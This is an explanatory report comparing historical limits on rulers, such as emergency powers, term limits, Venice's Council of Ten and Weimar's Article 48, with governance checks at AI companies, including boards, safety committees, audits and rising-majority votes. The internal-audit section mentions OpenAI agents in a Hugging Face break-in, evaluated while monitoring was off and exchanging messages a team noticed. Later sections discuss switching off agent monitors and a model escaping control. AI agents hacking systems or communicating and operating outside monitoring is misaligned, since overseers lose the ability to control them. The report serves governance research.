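In the terms of the game, the rule requires two groups that both want the ruler gone to also agree on what comes next. This makes removal rarer but more likely to last. OpenAI's directors had no such rule, and they dismissed Altman without first finding a successor committed to their decision.

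The first attempt to use the rule came in April 1972, after Willy Brandt lost his majority as members left his coalition over his policy toward Eastern Europe. The opposition nominated Rainer Barzel, who needed 249 votes in a secret ballot and got 247. East Germany's secret police had paid at least one opposition member to withhold his vote, as its former spy chief later confirmed. Brandt stayed in office but failed to win a budget vote the next day. With neither side holding a majority, he deliberately lost a confidence vote to bring about an early election, which he won.

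The rule worked as intended in 1982, when the Free Democrats changed sides and the Bundestag replaced Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl, with seven more votes than required. That remains its only successful use. The rule has lasted partly because each large party expects to hold the chancellorship at some point and will then want its protection. But it also protects a bad chancellor if the opponents cannot unite. A company that adopted such a rule would make hasty dismissals less likely but would also give its chief executive more security.

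### India prepares for the next emergency

In June 1975 an Indian court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of election offenses and canceled her seat in Parliament. Thirteen days later, India's president signed a proclamation of emergency on her advice, before her cabinet had discussed it. The constitution allowed an emergency in response to an "internal disturbance", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any protest. Her government censored the press and jailed more than 100,000 people without trial.

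The courts did not stop Indira Gandhi. In 1976 India's Supreme Court ruled by four to one that prisoners could not challenge their detention while the emergency lasted. Gandhi's government later passed over the one dissenting judge, H. R. Khanna, when it was his turn to become chief justice.

Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost. The new Parliament passed the 44th Amendment the following year, and its provisions closely track what had gone wrong:

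| Weakness in 1975 | Rule after the amendment |
|---|---|
| An "internal disturbance" was enough | The threat must be war, external aggression or armed rebellion |
| The prime minister could act without the cabinet | The cabinet must give its advice in writing |
| Parliament had two months to approve, by an ordinary majority | It has one month, and needs two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members in each house |
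| An approved emergency had no fixed end | Parliament must renew it every six months |
| The government could suspend court protection of life and liberty | It cannot |

A tenth of the lower house can also demand a special sitting within 14 days to vote on ending an emergency. A small minority can therefore put the question to everyone at once, much as an election does in Fearon's model.

Gandhi returned to power in 1980 and left the amendment in place. Its first serious test came under her son Rajiv, during an insurgency in the state of Punjab. In 1988 his government amended the constitution to allow an emergency there over an internal disturbance, and to allow the right to life and liberty to be suspended during it. His party held about three-quarters of the lower house, so it could easily get the large majorities that an amendment required. He never used the new power, and the next government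 repealed it less than two years after it was passed.

India has not had a national emergency since 1977. This is encouraging but only moderate evidence that the amendment works, because no party had a majority in the lower house on its own for 25 years after 1989, and governments could use harsh security laws without declaring an emergency. The Punjab episode also shows that a parliamentary vote is a weak check on a leader whose own party holds most of the seats. OpenAI's overlapping boards raise a similar doubt about whether one board can check another when they share members.

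### Venice's temporary council stays for 487 years

In June 1310 a group of Venetian nobles led by Bajamonte Tiepolo tried to overthrow the government. The next month the Great Council, the assembly of the city's nobles, created the Council of Ten to deal with the conspirators. Its mandate was meant to last only about two months, but the Great Council kept renewing it and made it permanent in 1335.

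The nobles built in several precautions. Members served for one year and could not immediately serve again, and no family could hold two seats at once. Three of the ten served as heads for a month at a time. The doge, the republic's elected head of state, and his six advisers sat with the council.

The Council of Ten faced its first major test in 1355, when Doge Marino Falier plotted to destroy the nobles' power and rule as a prince. The council discovered the plot, brought in 20 more nobles to help judge him, and had him beheaded within days.

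*Guarding the Guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2015) offers a general reason why such a system might last. Sharing power gives more people a stake in it, so more people will defend it. Venice's short terms gave many nobles a chance at high office that they would have lost under a prince. Ordinary Venetians had no such stake and no vote, and the Ten protected the nobility's republic more than the public.

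The council's speed and secrecy also made it dangerous. In 1457 it forced another doge, Francesco Foscari, to resign, although he had plotted against nobody. During the 16th century it took over much of the republic's secret diplomacy and finance from the Senate. In 1622 it executed a nobleman, Antonio Foscarini, for treason on false evidence, and admitted its mistake a few months after his death.

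Venice's nobles could still restrain the Council of Ten because they controlled the elections. In 1582 the Great Council refused to elect the additional members who had helped the Ten expand its influence, and the Senate regained control of finance and foreign policy. The Council of Ten survived until Napoleon brought down the republic in 1797.

The Great Council checked Venice's Council of Ten by refusing to elect its members. Anthropic's trustees have far less power than the Ten, but they choose their own successors, so no outside body can check them in this way.

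## Which limits on rulers failed, and what broke them?

Four famous limits on rulers failed in different ways. In Rome, an armed general set the terms of his own appointment as dictator. In Weimar Germany, the president could dissolve the parliament that had the power to cancel his emergency decrees. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down Congress's veto over national emergencies, and voters set aside the custom that presidents serve at most two terms. Americans have since restored the two-term limit but not Congress's veto.

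### Rome's six-month dictators

The Roman Republic normally had two consuls share its highest office, and each could block the other. In a war or other crisis, the Senate could ask a consul to name a dictator, who outranked everyone but was appointed for a stated task and had to step down within six months. Rome appointed dozens of dictators in the three centuries up to 202 BC, and the surviving histories record none who kept the office against the Senate's wishes.

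Practical conditions helped enforce the time limit on dictators. A dictator could not appoint himself, and the consuls stayed in office alongside him. His soldiers were mostly farmers who wanted to go home, and other nobles expected their own turn at high office, so a dictator who tried to stay on would have had few allies.

By the first century BC, many soldiers served for years and depended on their general for plunder and land. In 88 BC an assembly transferred command of a promising war in the east from the consul Sulla to his rival Marius. Sulla responded by leading his army against Rome. According to the ancient historian Appian, all but one of his senior officers refused to go, but the soldiers followed because they feared Marius would take other men to the war.

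After Sulla won a second civil war in 82 BC, an interim official put a law through the assembly that made him dictator for as long as he needed to reorganize the state, so he could legally stay past the six-month limit. He stepped down within about three years. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in early 44 BC, shortly before a group of senators murdered him. Rome then abolished the dictatorship, but Augustus soon gathered much the same power under other titles.

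The limit failed when Sulla was appointed, because nobody who had to approve his terms could safely refuse. An AI company has no soldiers, but OpenAI's old board also found that its formal authority was not enough when the staff sided with the chief executive. Objections from senior people may not help either if everyone below them follows the leader, as Sulla's officers discovered.

### Weimar's Article 48

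Germany's 1919 constitution was meant to keep emergency powers under parliamentary control. Article 48 let the president rule by decree and suspend seven basic rights to restore public order. He had to report these measures at once to the parliament, the Reichstag, and withdraw any it rejected. But Article 25 let him dissolve the Reichstag, and the election could be held up to 60 days later. The chancellor or a minister also had to countersign his decrees, but this was a weak safeguard because the president appointed the chancellor.

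In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected part of Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget plan. President Paul von Hindenburg enacted the plan by decree, and the Reichstag narrowly voted to cancel the decree. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and issued a revised decree before a new parliament could meet. In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

From then on, a party that voted to cancel a decree was in effect voting for another election, which might help the Nazis again. The Social Democrats, who had proposed canceling the July decree, now let Brüning's decrees stand. In 1932 the Reichstag passed only five laws, while Hindenburg issued more than 50 emergency decrees.

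Article 25 of the Weimar constitution barred the president from dissolving the Reichstag twice for the same reason, but he could always find another reason. Hindenburg dissolved it in September 1932, citing the danger that it would cancel his latest decree. The deputies voted 512–42 that day to cancel the decree and declare no confidence in Chancellor Papen, but the government treated the vote as void because Papen had already delivered the dissolution order.

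Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag two days later. On February 27 its building burned, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree suspending basic rights across Germany, when no parliament was sitting to cancel it. By the time the new one met, the government had arrested many of the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

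The German parliament's power to cancel emergency decrees failed because the president could dissolve parliament for using it. A rule against such dissolutions might have helped in 1930, when most deputies opposed the decree and the Nazis had 12 seats. It would have helped less by mid-1932, when parties hostile to the republic held most of the seats. Meta's directors have a similar weakness, since Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director who opposes him.

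### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s a Senate committee began studying how to end a state of emergency from 1950, which it thought was the only one still in force in the United States. It found four, including one over a postal strike, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Congress responded by passing the Act in 1976. Under the Act, an emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could end one sooner by a majority vote in both chambers, without the president's signature, and each chamber was to meet every six months to consider doing so.

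In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress could not overrule the executive with a resolution that bypassed the president. Two years later Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that it made little practical difference because a Congress that disagreed with the president would reach an impasse either way.

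But the amendment made it harder for Congress to end an emergency that the president wants to continue. If every member votes, ending one originally took 218 representatives and 51 senators. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so a president can now keep an emergency going with the support of just 34 senators.

| Emergency | House vote to end it | Senate vote to end it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
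| Southern border, March 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Trump vetoed it, and the House failed to override him |
| Southern border, September 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Trump vetoed it, and the Senate failed to override him |
| COVID-19, 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Biden signed it |
| Fentanyl from Canada, 2025–26 | 219–211 | 51–48, on an earlier resolution | The Supreme Court struck down the related tariffs nine days after the House vote |

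Under the 1976 rule, either pair of votes in 2019 would have ended the border emergency. Some members may have voted more freely because they expected a veto, but expecting one can also discourage members from voting to end an emergency. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs*, many House Republicans who privately opposed the tariffs voted to keep them because they knew Trump would veto the resolution. The one resolution that became law ended an emergency that Biden planned to end a month later.

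Congress shares the blame with the Supreme Court. The first resolution to end an emergency came in 2005, so Congress seems never to have used its stronger veto in the seven years it had it. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of a six-monthly review between 1980 and 2005. House majorities of both parties have since switched off the Act's fast-track procedure when it was inconvenient.

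The yearly deadline was weak from the start because the president decides whether to renew an emergency. By February 2026 presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the Act, and more than half were still in effect, including one from the Carter administration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court put the brakes on Trump* (2026).

That month the Supreme Court did restrain the president, ruling that the emergency law behind Trump's tariffs did not authorize any tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The ruling limited what the president may do in an emergency but did not restore Congress's power to end one. The 1983 decision also casts doubt on Congress's power to end a war without the president's signature. The House voted 215–208 in 2026 to end hostilities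 with Iran, but the measure's legal force was uncertain, according to The Nation's *The House Voted to End the Iran War*.

Congress could repair the Act by making emergencies expire unless it approves them. Aftergood (2019) describes a bill that would set the limit at 30 days in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a draft from June, would require Congress to approve renewals too. But in late November, Somin (2026) was still urging Congress to begin reform in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*.

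### The two-term custom

George Washington retired after two terms in 1797, and for more than 140 years no president served a third. The Constitution did not require the two-term limit, so parties and voters had to enforce it. Ulysses S. Grant failed to win his party's nomination for a third term in 1880, and Theodore Roosevelt lost when he tried to return to office in 1912.

In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt accepted a third nomination a few weeks after France fell to Germany. Voters could have enforced the two-term custom by rejecting him, but many preferred an experienced president in a dangerous time, and he won about 55% of the vote. He won again in 1944 and died the next year.

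Republicans took control of Congress in the 1946 elections and proposed the 22nd Amendment a few months later. The states ratified it in 1951. It bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, but it exempted Harry Truman, the sitting president, so he had less reason to fight it. Roosevelt's opponents were able to restore the two-term limit because he had left elections intact and they could win one.

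The Twenty-Second Amendment forbids electing a president a third time but does not explicitly forbid a third term. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) cites the law professor Akhil Amar's argument that a president could hold power for up to 16 years by alternating with the vice president. Interest in such loopholes revived after Trump's company sold "Trump 2028" merchandise (Mulholland, 2025, *The Twice and Future President*).

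A lifetime ban may also give a president more reason to resist. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that lets them return after a break. The break also gives other politicians time to build support. But a leader who expects to return has a reason to install a weak successor.

### How long constitutions last

Four cases picked because they failed cannot show how often limits fail. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years. Because many constitutions are still in force and nobody knows how long they will last, the three scholars estimate a hazard rate, the chance that a constitution will end at a given age if it has survived until then (I-CONnect, *Are Constitutions Like Marriage*, 2009).

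Many constitutions fail early. Ginsburg told the Illinois News Bureau that there is "a lot of infant mortality". If the risk of failure were the same every year, a median life of 19 years would imply a risk of about 3.6% a year.

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) treats executive ambition as a principal threat to constitutions and finds that wars and other crises destabilize them. Good design can lower the risk. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Ginsburg and Melton say Norway's has lasted mainly because it is easy to amend.

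However, a constitution can remain formally in force after its limits on rulers have stopped working. The Nazis, for example, never formally repealed the Weimar constitution. Countries also replace bad constitutions with better ones, so a short-lived constitution is not always a failure.

### How presidents get past term limits

Versteeg and colleagues identified 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term was due to end. They used news reports and scholarship to find out what each president did, leaving out jokes and passing remarks.

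The study counted 60 attempts to get around a term limit, about a quarter of the 234 leaders it covered. The share was about a third among leaders who reached the end of their last term, and about half if the strongest democracies were excluded. None of these leaders simply ignored the constitution.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have judges reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
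| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

All 16 presidents who tried to abolish term limits by constitutional amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 who wanted just one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think the first group succeeded because it included the most powerful presidents, while those less sure of their power asked for less.

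Resistance, mostly from the public, defeated 12 of the 15 failed amendments. In Burkina Faso, for example, protesters burned the parliament building. Amendments are easy to see and often need a referendum, so they give scattered opponents something to unite against. Self-enforcing limits need that kind of coordination.

Courts did much less to enforce term limits. Colombia's was the only national court to stop an attempt to evade them, when it blocked Álvaro Uribe's bid for a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried and failed. In 30% of the successful evasions, courts helped the president stay in office.

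Term limits work better where democracy is secure. Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, found that leaders of consolidated democracies obeyed them remarkably often. They think term limits are easier to enforce because they are clear. But a secure democracy also has free elections and a free press, so the limit itself may be only part of the reason leaders obeyed.

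### Do emergency rules restrain governments?

About 90% of constitutions contain rules for emergencies, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter in a book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, they and Mahdi Khesali examined 853 declared emergencies and identified 115, about 13%, as unlawful. In the other 87%, governments may have stayed within the law because it allowed them to do so much, rather than out of restraint.

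Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found by contrast that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher in countries with a stronger rule of law. One possible reason is that governments in these countries face more rules and their violations are easier to detect.

Permissive emergency provisions also raised the risk that governments would act unlawfully. This is surprising, because a government with generous powers has less need to exceed them. The finding counts against the idea that leaders will respect a limit if it gives them enough room in a crisis, though the study cannot rule out that governments inclined to overreach also wrote looser rules. AI companies' safety policies give them similar room by letting them relax some precautions if competitors are less careful.

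### How far does this apply to companies?

Staff and investors can leave a company much more easily than citizens can leave a country. This strengthens checks on an unpopular chief executive, who may lose engineers and funding even before the board acts, but weakens checks on a popular one, because staff can threaten to leave if the board removes the executive, as OpenAI's staff did. The overall effect on safety is probably negative, because employees who resign over a danger lose their access and influence inside the company, whereas citizens who protest against a president can usually protest again the next day.

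Courts make corporate checks stronger because a chief executive cannot appoint Delaware's judges or dismiss California's attorney general, whereas presidents can often fill the courts with allies. OpenAI accepted 20 conditions on its restructuring because it needed two attorneys general not to object. Still, somebody must have the right to sue, and a court can take away much of a check's legal protection, as the August 2026 ruling against the Ben & Jerry's directors shows. A company can also change which state's courts handle its internal disputes. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, soon after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay deal at Tesla.

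A company's rules are easier to amend than most constitutions, which makes its checks weaker in a crisis. Presidents who wanted longer terms often had to win a public fight first, and many lost. Anthropic's board only has to consult the trust before rewriting the company's safety policy, and most outsiders will not notice until the company publishes the new version. Norway's experience suggests that flexibility can help rules survive, but only if the people amending them want to preserve the rules' purpose. Checks that cannot be changed without an outsider's consent are harder to weaken. For example, neither OpenAI nor California can end their agreement alone.

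Competition over the most powerful AI may be decisive within a few years, so a check may not need to last long. At a constant 3.6% annual risk of failure, it would have an 83% chance of surviving five years. But the 3.6% rate comes from constitutions that were in force during calmer times for much of their existence. If intense competition raised the risk to, say, 20% a year, the chance would fall to 33%.

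A short race also makes checks weaker overall because it leaves less time to recover from a failure. India passed its new emergency rules three years after Indira Gandhi declared the Emergency, and Americans took 11 years to restore the two-term limit. If a company released a model that escaped human control, restoring the board's powers a few years later would not undo the damage.

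## What designs have been proposed to make a check hold in a crisis?

Lawyers and governance researchers have proposed safety committees required by law, auditors who report to the board, and votes that get harder to win the longer an emergency lasts. Most of these designs address one or two parts of the five-part test. Companies have adopted pieces of several designs, nearly always voluntarily.

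| Design | What triggers it | Who acts | Part of the test it mainly repairs | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety committee | A standing duty | Three independent directors | Independence, entrenchment | Only in voluntary forms |
| Internal audit | A yearly plan or a complaint | Auditors who report to the board | Information | Most listed companies, but little sign of it for AI safety |
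| The committee's own staff and lawyer | A safety review or a dispute | The committee | Information, staying power | No public sign of it at OpenAI |
| Directors on the nonprofit's board only | A vote on the company's directors | The nonprofit's board | Independence | OpenAI, for two of eleven directors |
| A successor and an explanation ready in advance | A plan to dismiss the chief executive | The board | Staying power | Ordinary succession plans are common |
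| Enforcement by a public authority | A breach of the charter or an agreement | An attorney general | Entrenchment | OpenAI |
| Rising majorities | A vote to keep suspending a rule | The board | Entrenchment | South Africa's constitution, in a simple form |

### A safety committee required by law

The law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) argue in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that states should amend their corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. They model it on the audit committee of a listed company. Its three members would all be independent directors with expertise in AI safety. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, call for regular audits and hold managers to the framework.

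A chief executive could not dissolve Fan and Nguyen's proposed committee in about a week, as Google did with its council. But the committee would have no veto. On a seven-member board, the other four directors could reject its framework, or accept the framework and still approve a risky release. A founder with most of the votes could pick three agreeable experts for the committee, and a company could move its legal home to a state without the requirement. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is already stronger in one respect, since it can halt a release by itself.

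Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can meet part of it by making a board committee or an independent body responsible for overseeing severe risks, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Companies may also comply with the underlying law in other ways, as the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

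The six companies carrying out the White House accord "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that the accord has no legal weight, though President Trump called it "morally binding". At SpaceX, Elon Musk could remove any director who sat on such a committee.

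### Auditors who answer to the board

Directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a team of employees who report to the board instead of the chief executive. If the head of risk told the directors that a model was safe, the head of audit would tell them how far to trust the tests behind that claim. The auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company was following its own safety framework.

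Worried employees could also describe a dangerous model to the auditors without taking secrets outside the company, and the auditors could take the case to the board. OpenAI's three dismissed researchers got into trouble partly over what they told outside safety groups, so a trusted contact inside the company might have helped them.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide internal audits into three levels. In the case of the Hugging Face break-in, a model-level audit would have tested how good OpenAI's agents were at hacking. A system-level audit would have checked whether the monitoring software was running during the evaluations, which it was not. A governance-level audit would have examined whether the team that noticed the agents' messages in May had to tell the safety committee. Gomez and colleagues rate governance-level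 audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, with findings that stay valid longest.

Major models come out roughly every 110 days, by an estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite, so a yearly audit would cover about three models, most of them already released. More frequent audits take more of the engineers' time, and auditors who see code and test results create another way for secrets to leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving different auditors different levels of access.

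Managers can also win auditors over informally, which Schuett describes as a constant problem in other industries. It would help if the board alone could set the head auditor's pay or dismiss them.

Listed companies and banks have used internal audit for decades, mostly to check their finances and controls. In 2024 Schuett knew of no frontier AI company with an internal audit team, and in late 2025 Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking whether these companies followed their safety frameworks. The EU code now calls for an internal audit team or an equivalent. Embedded evaluators do some of the same work, but they report mainly to the public.

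### People who work only for the overseers

Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose, in specific numbers, how much money, staff and access to its technology the safety committee receives, and to say whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer.

A board would most need its own lawyer in a dispute with the chief executive. A company's general counsel usually reports to the chief executive, and so would have a conflict of interest in advising directors on whether they could halt a release or dismiss the executive demanding it.

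Ten experts, each paid a hypothetical $1 million a year, would cost only $10 million a year, or about 0.005% of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, which Not For Private Gain values at nearly $200 billion. But the committee would have to choose the experts itself. Otherwise management could assign it loyal employees or steer it toward a law firm that hoped for more of the company's business.

Directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board are useful for a similar reason, since they can judge the company's decisions without having voted for them. OpenAI has two such directors, Zico Kolter and now Paul Christiano. Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), which should help him stay informed despite the separation.

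If four of the nine shared directors gave up their company seats, six of the nonprofit's eleven directors would be outsiders. Those six could replace the company's directors without any insider's vote. The arrangement would fail if the outsiders were friends of the chief executive, and the boards would find it harder to coordinate.

### Preparing to dismiss a chief executive

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it had neither a committed successor nor a convincing public explanation. According to Fan and Nguyen, Greg Brockman said that Mira Murati was the only manager who knew about the dismissal in advance. In their letter, the staff told the directors that the board was not competent to oversee OpenAI.

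Before voting to remove a chief executive, the directors should show the evidence to a successor and get a signed commitment to take the job. They should also have their own lawyer approve a statement that gives at least one concrete example of what the chief executive did. West Germany made having a successor a legal condition of removing a chancellor, but a company could make this preparation normal practice instead of a requirement, so that the board could still act at once in an emergency.

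The more people directors involve in preparing to remove a chief executive, the more likely the plan is to leak. If each person they told had a 5% chance of tipping off the chief executive, telling six people would create a 26% risk of a leak. Directors can avoid some of this risk by keeping a standing plan that names an emergency successor. Many companies have one in case the chief executive dies or falls ill, so it wouldn't reveal an intention to remove anyone. The directors would still have to keep the evidence and the statement secret.

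A chief executive could defeat a succession plan by driving out strong deputies or making sure the named successor was loyal. The successor might also back out if the staff rebelled. No frontier AI company has published a plan for a dismissal that its staff oppose.

### Enforcement from outside the company

California can go to court if OpenAI breaks its 2025 agreement, and an attorney general has no stake in the company's share price and need not fear a staff walkout. Legislators could extend state enforcement to other companies. Delaware, for example, could let its attorney general, and not only shareholders, sue the directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic for neglecting its mission.

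Most lawsuits would be too slow to settle a boardroom crisis, although the Hershey case shows that a judge can issue a temporary order quickly. Attorneys general may also have political motives or know little about AI. But at Meta or SpaceX, where the founder can outvote everyone else, outside enforcement is the only one of these designs the founder could not easily control.

From August 2, 2026, the European Commission can act more directly by demanding information or access to a model, or even ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But it enforces the EU's AI Act, not a company's own charter.

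### Votes that get harder to win

In 2004, Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, designed a rule meant to let a government detain suspects after a major terrorist attack without keeping that power for years. The executive could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Opposition members would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees and could see every document.

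Under this rule, the longer the emergency lasts, the fewer legislators it takes to end it. Ackerman insisted on an actual attack as the trigger, because a leader can always cite secret reports that one is coming. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version: parliament can extend an emergency the first time by a simple majority, but each later extension needs 60%.

Suppose an AI company has a rule that its agents may not do research unless monitoring software is running. A competitor pulls ahead, and the chief executive wants to switch off the monitors to free up computing power. A suspension of the rule ends automatically unless enough of the company's seven directors vote to extend it.

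| Period of suspension | Votes needed | Directors who can end it by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 4 | 4 |
| Next 30 days | 5 | 3 |
| Each later 30 days | 6 | 2 |

Under ordinary majority voting, four directors could keep the monitors off indefinitely. If the required majority rose over time, four directors could do so for only 30 days and five for only 60. This would help a body such as Anthropic's trust, because even if two of its four directors sided with management, the other two could end the suspension after 60 days.

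The rule fails if the chief executive has packed the board. If six of the seven directors always support the chief executive, they can keep the monitors off by outvoting the seventh every month. As an invented example, suppose each director independently has a 70% chance of siding with the chief executive and never changes sides. The chance of an indefinite suspension is then 87% under simple majority voting and 33% under the rising rule. But if the chief executive has chosen directors who are each 95% likely to agree, the chance under the rising rule is 96%.

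Directors could also evade the rule. Four directors who could not win a fifth vote might amend the safety policy by an ordinary majority, so amendments would have to require at least six votes or an outsider's consent. Directors might also let the suspension lapse for a day and then declare a new one. To prevent this, Ackerman proposed lowering the threshold only gradually after an emergency ends, so a board that had reached the six-vote stage would still need six votes the following month.

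A required majority that rises over time does not protect against an irreversible decision. Thirty days is enough time to release a model that anyone can download and keep, so a decision like that should need six votes from the start.

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) argue that an emergency under Ackerman's original proposal could still last hundreds of days, and that once the official label existed, politicians would find it hard not to use it, for fear of looking soft. They also criticize Ackerman for leaving it unclear exactly which powers the government would gain. A company faces the same difficulties, because a formal procedure for suspending a safety rule could make suspensions seem normal. Listing in advance which rules the board may suspend would help, as would requiring a trigger that outsiders can verify, such as a competitor's release.

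No frontier AI company is publicly known to use rising majorities in this way.

### What the designs would cost

Most of these designs would sometimes slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws that took more weeks or months to fix. He argues that such a delay can also benefit the company, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But Bard's mistakes were embarrassing rather than catastrophic, and an audit of safety procedures might have missed them.

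Directors on a safety committee who lack technical knowledge could approve whatever the engineers put in front of them, but experts are scarce. Fan and Nguyen suggest that a venture capital association keep a public list of willing AI researchers, and Schuett wants companies to train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked at the companies that build them, and may own stock in them or hope to return.

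Investors might pay less for a company whose overseers can stop its products. Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that their committee would cost start-ups money they need to build models. OpenAI still reached a value of $852 billion under nonprofit control, but that may only mean investors do not expect the nonprofit to use its powers.

The hardest objection to answer is that competitors would not have to follow the same rules. A Delaware law cannot bind a Chinese developer. This objection is serious for audits and committees that delay releases, but weak against giving a committee its own lawyer, naming a successor or appointing directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board, because none of these slows the company down until there is a dispute.
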